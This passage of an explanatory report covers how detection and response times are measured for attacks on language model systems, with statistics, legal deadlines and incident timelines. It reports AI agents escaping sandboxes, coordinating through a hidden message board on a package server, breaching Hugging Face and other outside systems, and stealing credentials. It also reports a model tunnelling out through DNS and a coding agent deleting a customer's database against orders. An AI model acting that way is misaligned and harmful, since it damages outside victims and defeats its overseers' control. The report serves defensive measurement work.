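| Mean time to contain | The defender recognises the attack | The attack stops | 10 minutes |
| Mean time to patch | The defender recognises the attack | The technique no longer works | About three days |
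| Dwell time | The attacker gets in | The defender detects the intrusion | 30 minutes |

Dwell time is the value of D for an intrusion, and security firms usually report the median. Dwell time suits stolen accounts better than prompt injection, because a prompt injection attacker may never have access of their own.

Even MTTD can be measured in more than one way. Center for Internet Security's *The CIS Security Metrics* (2009), whose definitions were agreed by a hundred specialists, subtracts the date of occurrence from the date of discovery. Either a person or a system can make the discovery, and the time when an incident handler verified the incident goes in a separate, optional field. A company could therefore count the 10:05 alert as the discovery and report a D of five minutes instead of 30.

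The start of an incident is often uncertain too. In that case, the Center for Internet Security uses the latest time at which the incident could have occurred. If the logs show only that an attacker stole a password between Monday and Thursday, the measurement starts on Thursday, so the resulting average is closer to a lower limit than a best estimate.

### Four meanings of MTTR

Companies use "MTTR" for several intervals. *MTBF, MTTR, MTTA, MTTF*, a guide from the software company Atlassian, lists four, in which the R stands for repair, respond, recovery or resolve. To apply them to the example, suppose engineers start the repair at 10:00 the next day. Two days later they switch the mail tool back on with its new restriction, and they then spend one more day closing the same gap in other tools.

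| R stands for | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Engineers begin the repair | The tool works again | 48 hours |
| Respond | Software raises an alert | The tool works again | 71 hours 55 minutes |
| Recovery | The attack starts | The tool works again | 72 hours |
| Resolve | The attack starts | Engineers have also prevented a repeat | 96 hours |

R, the ten minutes from recognition to containment, matters most while documents are leaving the company, but none of these metrics measures it. Atlassian adds that teams usually count time to resolve in business hours. With an eight-hour day, the 96 hours would count as 32.

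Vendors' definitions diverge further. Contrast Security's *Metrics That Actually Matter* defines "mean time to detect" as the average time between an alert and an analyst opening it, which Atlassian calls time to acknowledge. Teams that average under 15 minutes reach the vendor's top level. This definition leaves out the time before the alert, so if an intruder reads customer records for a month before any alert appears and an analyst opens the alert ten minutes later, the detection time is ten minutes.

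### How averages mislead

Suppose a company detects five attacks in a year, after 5 minutes, 10 minutes, 20 minutes, 60 minutes and 30 days. The mean detection time is about six days and the median is 20 minutes. No attack took close to six days to detect, so the mean does not describe a typical case. The median does, but it would be the same if the slowest detection had taken a year.

Both figures can also move in the wrong direction:

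| What changes | Mean | Median | Effect on security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 days | 20 minutes | |
| The company never notices the 30-day attack | 24 minutes | 15 minutes | Worse |
| It also counts 95 trivial attempts, each detected in a minute | 7 hours | 1 minute | None |
| It searches old logs and finds two more intrusions, 200 and 300 days old | 76 days | 60 minutes | Better |

An attack that nobody detects has no detection time (D) and is left out of the average, so missing the worst attack can make the average look much better. The Center for Internet Security acknowledges that its measure assumes someone detects and reports the incidents.

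Trivial detections are easy to collect in a language model system, where a filter may recognise thousands of copies of an old jailbreak. The monitoring company Datadog warns in *What Is MTTR?* that better detection picks up smaller incidents, which can shift the average even if the team responds no differently. It advises grouping incidents by severity before comparing them, which would separate the 95 trivial attempts from the five real attacks.

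In the last row, good work makes the team's result look worse. The team could avoid this by reporting the results of such searches separately, or by grouping attacks by the month in which they began. But grouping by month makes recent months look fast until the slow cases come in, because any of last month's attacks that the team has already detected must have been detected quickly.

Dropping the extreme cases is usually a mistake. Brooker (2026), a cloud engineer, objects to trimmed means, which leave out the longest and shortest incidents, because the longest ones dominate what customers experience. In the example, the 30-day attack accounts for 99.8% of all the time that attackers spent undetected. The attack under way at a random minute of that time would last 29.9 days on average, compared with a mean of six days per attack. According to Brooker, the gap between these two averages grows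 with the variance of the durations divided by their mean, and in real systems it is often very large.

The mean is still the correct figure for the yearly loss formula, where the median would be far too low. But one attack out of five determines the mean, so last year's mean is a poor guide to next year's.

### Why averages rarely show improvement

A company that buys a monitoring product will want to know whether it now handles incidents faster. In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a 2021 Google report, Davidovič tested whether average incident duration can show this. SRE, or site reliability engineering, is the work of keeping online services running. Davidovič used records of 798, 350 and 2,186 incidents from three companies. He repeatedly drew two random samples, shortened every incident in one by 10% and compared the averages.

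The averages did not reliably show the improvement and often appeared to improve when nothing had changed. Medians and 95th percentiles did not work well either. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the durations and so gives less weight to extreme cases, worked only with 500 or more incidents.

Courtney Nash repeated the experiment on the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a collection of public reports about software failures. The database held 1,856 reports from 610 organisations in March 2022 (Nash, 2022, *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics*) and later grew to more than 10,000. In the conference talk *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash describes an imaginary product that makes every incident 10% shorter. For most companies, the simulated results varied so widely that the product often seemed to have made things worse. Only one company, with thousands of incidents,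 got results close to 10%, and even those were sometimes wrong.

Verica, the company behind the database, concluded that it was time to retire MTTR. It also found no correlation between an incident's duration and its severity. Nash adds that the durations are unreliable because someone has to decide when an incident began and ended, and that some records would give a negative duration.

It is less certain how far this applies to attacks, because the VOID reports mainly concern outages, which customers notice quickly, and some of the reports are only social media posts or news articles. But detection times for attacks range from seconds to more than a year, so they are probably at least as uneven, and most companies have far fewer attacks than outages.

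Others think that abandoning these measurements goes too far. In *Measuring Incident Duration*, security incident analyst jabenninghoff simulated incidents with a median duration of about 70 minutes, with 5% lasting more than nine hours. The simulation compared geometric means before and after an improvement and recorded how often a standard statistical test detected the difference.

| Real reduction in duration | Incidents in each period | How often the test detected it |
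|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 8% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 36% |
| 50% | 100 | 98% |

A company with 100 incidents a year would need about 80 years of records to confirm a 10% improvement in detection or response time. If it compared two periods of 100 incidents each, the ordinary mean time would get worse roughly a third of the time, despite the improvement. The company could see a halving of the time within two years, and jabenninghoff points out that pooled data from many organisations can reveal smaller changes.

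Given these results, most of the trend will be noise when a company has a few dozen incidents a quarter. This makes it hard to accept Contrast Security's advice that a company should compare itself with its own previous quarter because "the trend is the signal". Surfing Complexity's blog post *Fun with incident data and statistical process control* (2025) similarly argues that a past average has no predictive power when a process varies as much as the length of critical incidents at the internet company Cloudflare. Most were short, but one in November 2025 lasted about 7 hours and 40 minutes.

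### Better measures

A company can start by choosing a time limit that matters and reporting the share of known attacks it detected within that limit. The company with five attacks detected four within an hour, or 80%. If it later learns of five more that it never detected, the share falls to 40%, as it should, while the mean detection time for the detected attacks stays at six days. The share is still noisy in small samples. With 20 attacks a year, detecting two more within the limit raises it from 70% to 80%.

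Medians and high percentiles are useful for describing detection and response times. A manager who sees a median of 20 minutes and a 90th percentile of 12 days would know that the team handles most attacks quickly but has a serious problem with a few. A company with only 20 attacks should list the longest ones instead, because its 95th percentile depends almost entirely on one or two cases.

Some methods use cases that nobody has detected yet. The best known, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, comes from medical research, where some patients leave a study before it ends. Suppose a company stages ten test attacks, and its team detects four within an hour. Engineers have to stop two others, still undetected, after 12 hours. Of the four that continue, the team detects two after a day and never detects the rest. After the first hour, 60% of the attacks were undetected. Half of those that continued were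 still undetected after a day, so the estimated share undetected is half of 60%, or 30%. The company would report that it detects about 70% of such attacks within a day. Counting the two interrupted tests as failures to detect would give 60%, and leaving them out would give 75%.

This works only for attacks the company knows about. The company can estimate how many it has missed by comparing two independent sources. If software finds 40 attacks in a year, employees report 20, and 10 appear on both lists, the software found half of the attacks employees noticed. If the software also found half of all attacks, there were about 80, and the company knows of only 50. The real number is probably higher, because an injection that leaves no visible trace is likely to be on neither list.

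The most relevant measure for choosing between prevention and speed is the share of attacks contained before harm, meaning those where D + R was less than T. The company has to compare D + R with T for each attack, because averages can hide failures. Suppose it contains one attack after 10 minutes that caused harm after 5, and another after 100 minutes that would have caused harm after 10 hours. Its average D + R is 55 minutes and its average T is about five hours, yet it contained one of the two attacks too late. It also has to define harm in advance, or staff may later decide that whatever leaked was unimportant.

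Any measure of speed needs precision beside it, since a detector that flags every session detects every attack immediately.

### Counting what an agent does before detection

Detection time in minutes is a poor measure of how much an agent can do before it is caught. In five minutes, an agent that makes ten tool calls a second makes 3,000, and a hundred copies of it make 300,000. If a company switches to a model that works twice as fast, the possible damage may double even if detection time stays the same.

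It therefore makes sense to count the tokens the model wrote, the tools it called and the actions it completed before detection. The Qwen3Guard results count tokens, so they do not depend on the computer's speed. For an agent with tools, the number of irreversible actions is usually more informative than the number of tokens, because one payment can matter more than a thousand searches.

These counts should cover the whole attack. If an agent starts 20 others, counting each agent separately would make the attack look about one twentieth of its size. The company should also count the actions between recognition and containment, since an agent keeps working while people discuss whether to stop it. The human part of the response still needs to be measured in clock time, because an analyst takes about as long to read an alert whether the agent has made three tool calls or three thousand.

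### Planted attacks and replays

When a company plants its own attacks, it knows when each one started and how many it missed, which it rarely knows for real attacks. A team might place an instruction in a test email that makes the assistant send a dummy document to an address the company controls, then record when the alert appears, when an analyst recognises the attack and when somebody switches off the tool. It should run some tests at night and at weekends without warning the analysts. One manager has to know about each test so that nobody shuts down a service or calls the police because of it.

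Planted attacks only measure performance against techniques the team has thought of. A detector may also flag them because of a feature of the test itself, such as every dummy document having the same name. A team that detects all 20 planted attacks could still be missing up to about 14% of attacks of the same kind (at 95% confidence), because the sample is so small. Unlike a determined attacker, a tester who follows a script will not change the attack when the first attempt fails.

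In a replay, a security team runs the records of an old incident through its current detectors, as OpenAI did with the Hugging Face intrusion. A replay uses a real attack and takes little effort, so a company can repeat it after every change to its software.

A replay ends with the alert, so it does not show how long a tired analyst would take to believe the alert or whether the kill switch would work. The current detector has often learned from the incident being replayed, so it can be expected to perform well. A team can partly avoid this by keeping some incidents out of the training data. The records may also contain more than the live system had at the time, because investigators add evidence afterwards. A replay cannot show what would have happened next, since a blocked agent might have tried another route.

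### Published times for ordinary intrusions

Two security companies publish annual figures for conventional attacks. One is Google's Mandiant, which investigates breaches. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the global median dwell time in Mandiant's investigations rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who had obtained IT jobs under false pretences. The figures come from more than 500,000 hours of investigations. They cover organisations that called in outside investigators, so they probably leave out most intrusions that a company's own staff dealt with quickly, as well as those nobody found.

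Mandiant attributes the increase largely to more long intrusions, often through network edge devices that produce few useful records, so defenders did not necessarily become slower. In the same year, organisations first found the evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%.

Kutscher also reports how quickly some criminals who break into a network hand their access to a second group, which is relevant to T. The median time fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, so defenders alerted to the first group now have almost no time before the second arrives.

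IBM's figures look much worse. SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* gives IBM's averages as 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it, 247 in total. IBM conducts the study with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog.

IBM's 183 days and Mandiant's 14 are compatible, because IBM reports a mean and Mandiant a median. In the invented example, the same five attacks had a mean of six days and a median of 20 minutes. The samples also differ, because IBM studies only data breaches and relies on what organisations report.

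Both publishers have a commercial interest in this subject, since Mandiant sells investigations and IBM sells security software. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) credits extensive use of AI and automation with savings of $1.93m. Breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost an average of $5.65m, compared with $4.32m for shorter ones, according to eSecurity Planet's *IBM 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*. Faster detection may explain part of the difference, but large and complicated breaches are likely to take longer and cost more anyway.

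No comparable series appears to exist for language model systems. IBM (2026) reports that more than 20% of the organisations had a breach that targeted AI models or applications, but this figure does not measure detection time. Developers such as OpenAI have published targets and results for their own monitoring, but each chooses its own starting point. A useful series would need a shared definition of an incident, a shared starting event, and enough companies willing to report embarrassing attacks.

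### Legal reporting deadlines

Some laws set a deadline for reporting an incident to the authorities. The table covers rules in force in December 2026 and those with a fixed start date.

| Rule | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | 72 hours, where feasible | The company becomes aware of a breach of personal data |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved |
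| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider, or in some cases the deploying company, becomes aware of the incident |
| California's frontier AI law (SB 53) | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of the incident or has good reason to believe that one occurred |

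For a company that only uses an email assistant, the GDPR is usually the most important of these. It applies if the assistant leaks customers' personal details, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier that processes the data for the company must report a breach to the company without undue delay. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the 72-hour deadline to 96 hours and limiting the duty to breaches that are likely to cause a high risk. California and New York give companies 30 days from discovery to notify residents whose personal data has leaked.

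The code of practice is voluntary, but it spells out a duty in the AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The separate deadlines for high-risk systems will have little effect until the postponed rules for those systems begin to apply in December 2027.

The two state AI laws apply to developers of the largest models and cover only very serious events. In California, these include losing control of a model, if this causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A prompt injection that leaks a contract would not qualify.

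Every deadline in the table starts only once someone knows about the problem, so none of them limits D. A company that takes 198 days to notice a leak still has 72 hours from then to report it under the GDPR. It could still face penalties for the delay, because the GDPR separately requires appropriate security, and regulators can ask whether the company had the means to notice a breach promptly.

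People can also disagree about when a company became aware of a breach. European data protection authorities consider a company aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, and they allow a short investigation first. In the email example, the company would probably count as aware from 10:30, when the analyst recognised the attack. If nobody had read the alert for four days, a regulator might well ask why the company hadn't investigated it sooner. The company should therefore record when the alert appeared, when someone opened it and when they became reasonably certain.

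## Detection delays in recorded incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal evaluations that ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products. The delays are therefore a poor guide to how quickly OpenAI would notice a ChatGPT customer misusing a model. But few attacks by language model systems have such a detailed public record. OpenAI has dated its alerts and decisions over about ten weeks, many to the minute, so anyone can calculate D and compare it with what staff knew at the time. All times below are in UTC.

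### Warnings before the breach

The evaluation was ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' maximum capabilities, so it switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. It also left out its production system prompts and automatic reviewers. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal server running Artifactory.

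The problem began in earlier training runs. OpenAI's technical report describes a note that an agent left on the package server on 12 May to ask for a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board for agents that were supposed to work alone. On 26 May, agents also used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access.

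Agents in an ExploitGym evaluation gained administrator access to the package server at 20:15 on 26 June. On 27 June, no more than 28 hours later, a security tool raised an alert about a port sweep, a scan that checks which services on a network respond. Responders traced it to the evaluation and found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not have to stop. The agents kept administrator access for another eight days.

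The agents' heavy use crashed the server late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and responders opened a security incident at 19:50. This time they found an unauthorised user account and other evidence that someone had taken over the server. They switched it off that day, cancelled the agents' credentials and brought a rebuilt server online at 01:16 on 6 July. The repair closed the route the agents had used to become administrators. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it also wiped the message board as a side effect. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

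Evaluations resumed on 7 July. At 00:06 on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a different weakness, and by that afternoon they had a new message board.

### The breach and its discovery

The agents were looking for answers to their evaluation tasks. On 9 July, one of them broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. On 10 July, another found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board.

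The attack on Hugging Face's own servers began on 11 July. A server exposed production credentials at 04:38, and at 16:07 an agent ran its first command on a worker, one of the machines that process datasets. In under 13 hours, the agents went from access to one worker to administrator access across several clusters (groups of servers managed together). By the end of 13 July, they had run code on 41 workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

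Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 on 19 July, was about unusual activity by accounts connected with the package server. Nothing in it pointed to Hugging Face. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials, and said it had found OpenAI's server name in its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

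Each company held half of the evidence. OpenAI could have identified its agents from its own records, and Hugging Face had found the name of an OpenAI server, but the companies did not compare findings until four days after the public announcement.

### Calculating D for OpenAI

According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI did not know about the breach until a week after it happened. This is correct if the week starts when the attack ended on 13 July. D starts when an attack begins, and this one has several possible beginnings:

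| Starting point | Date and time | D up to the alert on 19 July |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first note on the message board | 12 May, 17:06 | 68 days |
| Agents first reach the internet through the server | 26 May, 18:24 | 54 days |
| Agents reach the internet after the rebuild | 8 July, 00:06 | 11.5 days |
| An agent runs code in the Modal customer's application | 9 July, 08:30 | 10.1 days |
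| A Hugging Face server gives out production credentials | 11 July, 04:38 | 8.3 days |
| An agent runs a command on a Hugging Face worker | 11 July, 16:07 | 7.8 days |

These figures measure the delay only up to the alert. OpenAI recognised at some point on 20 July that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and measuring up to then adds between 12 and 36 hours to each figure.

The detection delay in this attack is probably best measured from 8 July. By then, the agents had escaped their restrictions and could harm outsiders, and OpenAI had the means to notice. For Hugging Face, 11 July is a better starting point, because its servers were not attacked before then.

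Using the two dates in May gives longer delays but describes them badly. An internal team saw the message board and the internet access around 26 May, so a D of 54 days counts something OpenAI's staff had noticed as undetected. The long delay was in getting that knowledge to people who understood it and could act on it.

### What Hugging Face detected

Hugging Face noticed the attack about a week before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week", largely with its own AI. According to SecurityBrief UK, a language model separates important signals from routine activity in the company's security records. The system flagged the attack by connecting several signals, none of which revealed it alone.

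noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives the company's own dates for the attack. The first action was at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. That makes four and a half days, although most of the activity took place within a single day.

These dates put limits on D. If "earlier this week" means Monday 13 July or later, Hugging Face recognised the intrusion between 43 and 58 hours after its server first gave out credentials. OpenAI took more than eight days after the same event to recognise it. Hugging Face had an easier task in one respect, because a stranger running commands on a production server is unusual, while at OpenAI the same agents were taking a hacking test that involved attacks.

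After detection, Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded actions and reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days, according to Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers*. This helped the company identify which credentials it had to replace.

OpenAI (2026) said in its first announcement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. This is accurate for the activity on 19 July, but Hugging Face had stopped the attack on its own systems six days earlier.

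### How much time each company had

The minute-by-minute record also makes it possible to estimate T, the time to harm, which is rarely available for real attacks. This table counts from 04:38 on 11 July, when a Hugging Face server first gave out credentials:

| What the agents had done | Time elapsed |
|---|---|
| Shared the credentials with other agents | 26 minutes |
| Run a command on a Hugging Face worker | 11.5 hours |
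| Gained administrator-level access across several clusters | Less than 25 hours |
| Copied a 731-megabyte private dataset to OpenAI's environment | 37 hours |
| Downloaded source code | 44 hours |
| Carried out their last recorded action | 58 hours |

Hugging Face would have had to detect and contain the attack within 26 minutes to stop the credentials from spreading, and within just under two days to protect its source code. It contained the attack too late to prevent any of the harms in the table, though it may have prevented others.

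OpenAI had much more time to detect the attack. The agents reached the internet 32 hours before they broke into the Modal customer's application and 76 hours before they obtained anything from Hugging Face's server. If someone at OpenAI had noticed the escape and stopped the evaluation within a day, neither break-in would have happened. Quick detection could have replaced better prevention, but only at OpenAI, where the attack started.

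Response was also slow on 19 July. Responders began stopping the evaluation runs at 17:37, five and a half hours after the alert. Between the alert and 14:43, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's own systems, including credentials for the security monitoring tool's sensors. Responders would have had to act within two hours and 40 minutes of the alert to prevent this. At 16:48, an agent created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

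Full containment took longer. OpenAI blocked new runs of the evaluation by 20 July and thought it had shut down everything that used the research model's family by 23 July. It then found one more version with a little traffic and shut it down on 29 July. Depending on which event counts as containment, R was five and a half hours, about a day, or ten days.

### Late signals and misjudged signals

OpenAI lacked a signal only between 8 and 19 July. In the previous six weeks, it received three warnings and underestimated each one. A faster detector would have helped with the July gap but not with the warnings.

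The alert of 27 June was the best opportunity to prevent the breach. It reached people quickly, and they investigated and correctly identified what the agents were doing. But they let the run continue, and the attack on Hugging Face came two weeks later. If they had stopped the run and paused such evaluations until someone understood how the agents were communicating, the breach would probably not have happened.

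Their decision was harder to get right at the time than it looks in hindsight. The agents were taking a test that asked them to exploit software, so a network scan may have looked like part of the exercise. The staff on call also may not have heard what another team had seen in May. Someone who knew about both the scan and the May observations would have known that agents had been evading their restrictions for a month, in more than one kind of task.

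On 5 July, responders recognised a serious compromise and acted within hours, but they repaired only the weakness they had found, without asking what else the agents could do with the same server. Evaluations resumed two days later. Like a patch against one wording of a jailbreak, the repair left other routes open, and the agents needed only a day to find another way out.

OpenAI is slightly inconsistent about how much blame it accepts. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while the summary it published the same day says "should have". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

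There were no alerts from 8 to 19 July simply because OpenAI's misalignment monitors were not running on these evaluations. On 6 July, the rebuilt server rejected three attempts to reach outside addresses, and on 9 July OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent from getting online. OpenAI mentions no alert from either event. Both controls stopped the attempts, and an alert on repeated refusals might also have helped OpenAI detect them.

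Most of this timeline depends on OpenAI's own account. METR and Redwood Research independently investigated the agents' behaviour, and Redwood Research notes that they took no payment. But they concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's investigation process was outside their scope. They did not check how staff handled the alerts in May and June, when the most important mistakes seem to have been made.

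### The October replay

In August, OpenAI claimed that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. On 29 October, it published more precise timings from the replay mentioned earlier. In the replay, the new monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today.

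That would be a large improvement on 11.5 days, but the two figures may not be measured from the same starting point. If the escape was the internet access at 00:06 on 8 July, an alert half an hour later would have come 76 hours before Hugging Face's server gave out credentials, which is much longer than "more than 30 hours" suggests. The figure fits better with a second escape late on 9 July, when an agent broke out of its sandbox and then got past the network controls. In that case, the replay's D would be roughly two days when measured from 8 July. An alert at that point would still have come in time to protect Hugging Face, but not the Modal customer.

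While reviewing old records after the incident, OpenAI improved its monitor specifically to catch the kinds of behaviour that had occurred. It is unclear how much of that work went into the system it tested in October. If much of it did, the replay is weak evidence of how well the system would detect a new attack. Nobody has published an independent check of the result.

An alert on 9 July would also have helped only if staff had responded more firmly than they did on 27 June. OpenAI's 30-minute rule now makes a firmer response more likely.

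The replay indicates that the records contained enough evidence to detect the escape early, and that much of the delay came from leaving the monitors off. OpenAI has since closed most of that monitoring gap. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), OpenAI now monitors all internal deployments that use tools and trains its frontier models without live internet access.

### The September escape

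A real incident on 20 September is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI could not tune its monitors to it beforehand. During a training run, a model used DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to reach the internet from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. The automatic kill switch failed during this run, as described earlier.

The alert came within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Including the time the reviewer needed to understand it, D was probably a little over 18 minutes, about 900 times faster than the 11.5 days in July. But the run then continued for about two and a half hours. Response was nearly 90% of the total time, so an instant detector would have saved only 15 minutes.

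In July, the agents first broke into an outside system more than 32 hours after reaching the internet, so detecting them in less than three hours would have been fast enough. Models that attack more quickly would leave less time. OpenAI responded to the incident by pausing reinforcement learning for its frontier models while it strengthened containment, which suggests it did not regard fast detection as sufficient.

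This is still a single case, and OpenAI had been looking specifically for escapes to the internet since July. It is harder to say how quickly the monitors would notice an agent misusing a tool it was allowed to use.

### Other incidents

The public record is much thinner for other cases, and the dates often only set limits on D.

On 18 June 2026, around the time of the early warnings, OpenAI's agents accessed a portal of Medicare, the US government's health insurance programme for older people. OpenAI knew about the access in August, so the detection delay D was between 44 and 74 days. The case became public on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

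Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The first breach was in April, so if Anthropic learned of it shortly before the announcement, D was between three and four months. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident nine days earlier, which may have prompted Anthropic to search its old records. Meta has also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

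In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by human attackers, a group it calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used the coding agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Over the next ten days, it worked out how large the campaign was and banned accounts as it found them. It did not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot calculate D. The ten days show that containment can be gradual when an attacker has many accounts and the defender finds them one by one.

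In July 2025, a coding agent that the software company Replit had built on Anthropic's Claude models deleted the live database of a customer, Jason Lemkin, although he had told it to make no changes. Lemkin noticed soon afterwards, but the deletion was already complete. He got his data back by restoring an earlier version. He also complained publicly, and within days Replit began separating customers' test databases from their live ones.

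| Incident | Start | First signal | Recognition | Containment | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | 8 July 2026 | 19 July, after warnings from 26 May | 20 July | 19 to 29 July | OpenAI's security monitoring |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | By 13 July | By 13 July | 13 July | Hugging Face's anomaly detection |
| OpenAI training run | 20 September 2026 | Within 15 minutes | Review began 3 minutes later | About 2.5 hours later | OpenAI's misalignment monitors |
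| Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | Unclear | August | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's evaluations | April 2026 | Unclear | By 30 July | Unclear | Unclear |
| GTG-1002 espionage | Unclear | Mid-September 2025 | Within about ten days | Over about ten days | Anthropic |
| Replit's coding agent | July 2025 | Soon after the deletion | Soon after the deletion | Too late to prevent the deletion | The customer |

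Averaging these rows would be a mistake because they mix attacks by people with cases where agents acted outside their scope. They also mix tests with incidents in products in ordinary use. The Hugging Face intrusion appears twice with very different delays, because D depends on the defender as much as on the attack.

### Which incidents become public

Incidents with an outside victim are more likely to become public. Hugging Face published its announcement before OpenAI knew it was involved, so OpenAI could not have kept the intrusion itself secret. When an assistant leaks a contract inside one company, nobody else may ever find out, and the company often has no duty to announce it. This probably explains why most of the table concerns AI developers, even though far more companies deploy models than train them.

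Some incidents are discovered only because investigators are looking for something else. While studying the larger July attack, OpenAI found that agents in an unrelated training workload had used exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face accounts on 26 May. The company might never have found this without that investigation, which could not have revealed it before 20 July. OpenAI published the finding on 26 August, so D was between 54 and 92 days.

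Attacks that are stopped quickly are also missing from the record. Suppose a company suffers 100 attacks in a year. It stops 60 within an hour and tells nobody, discovers 10 after about a month and announces them, and never notices the other 30. The company detects most attacks within an hour and misses almost a third completely, but anyone who relied on its announcements would think it typically takes a month to detect an attack.

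Developers can also choose which successes to publish. OpenAI described the replay and the September escape in an article about how well its monitoring works, and it would have had less reason to include an escape that the monitors took a week to notice. A company's disclosures would be more informative if it published every incident above a fixed level of severity, even if its average detection delay looked worse.

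Legal investigations may eventually make the record less selective. Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and other states have asked the company to preserve internal documents. These could show who knew about the message board in May and whom they told.
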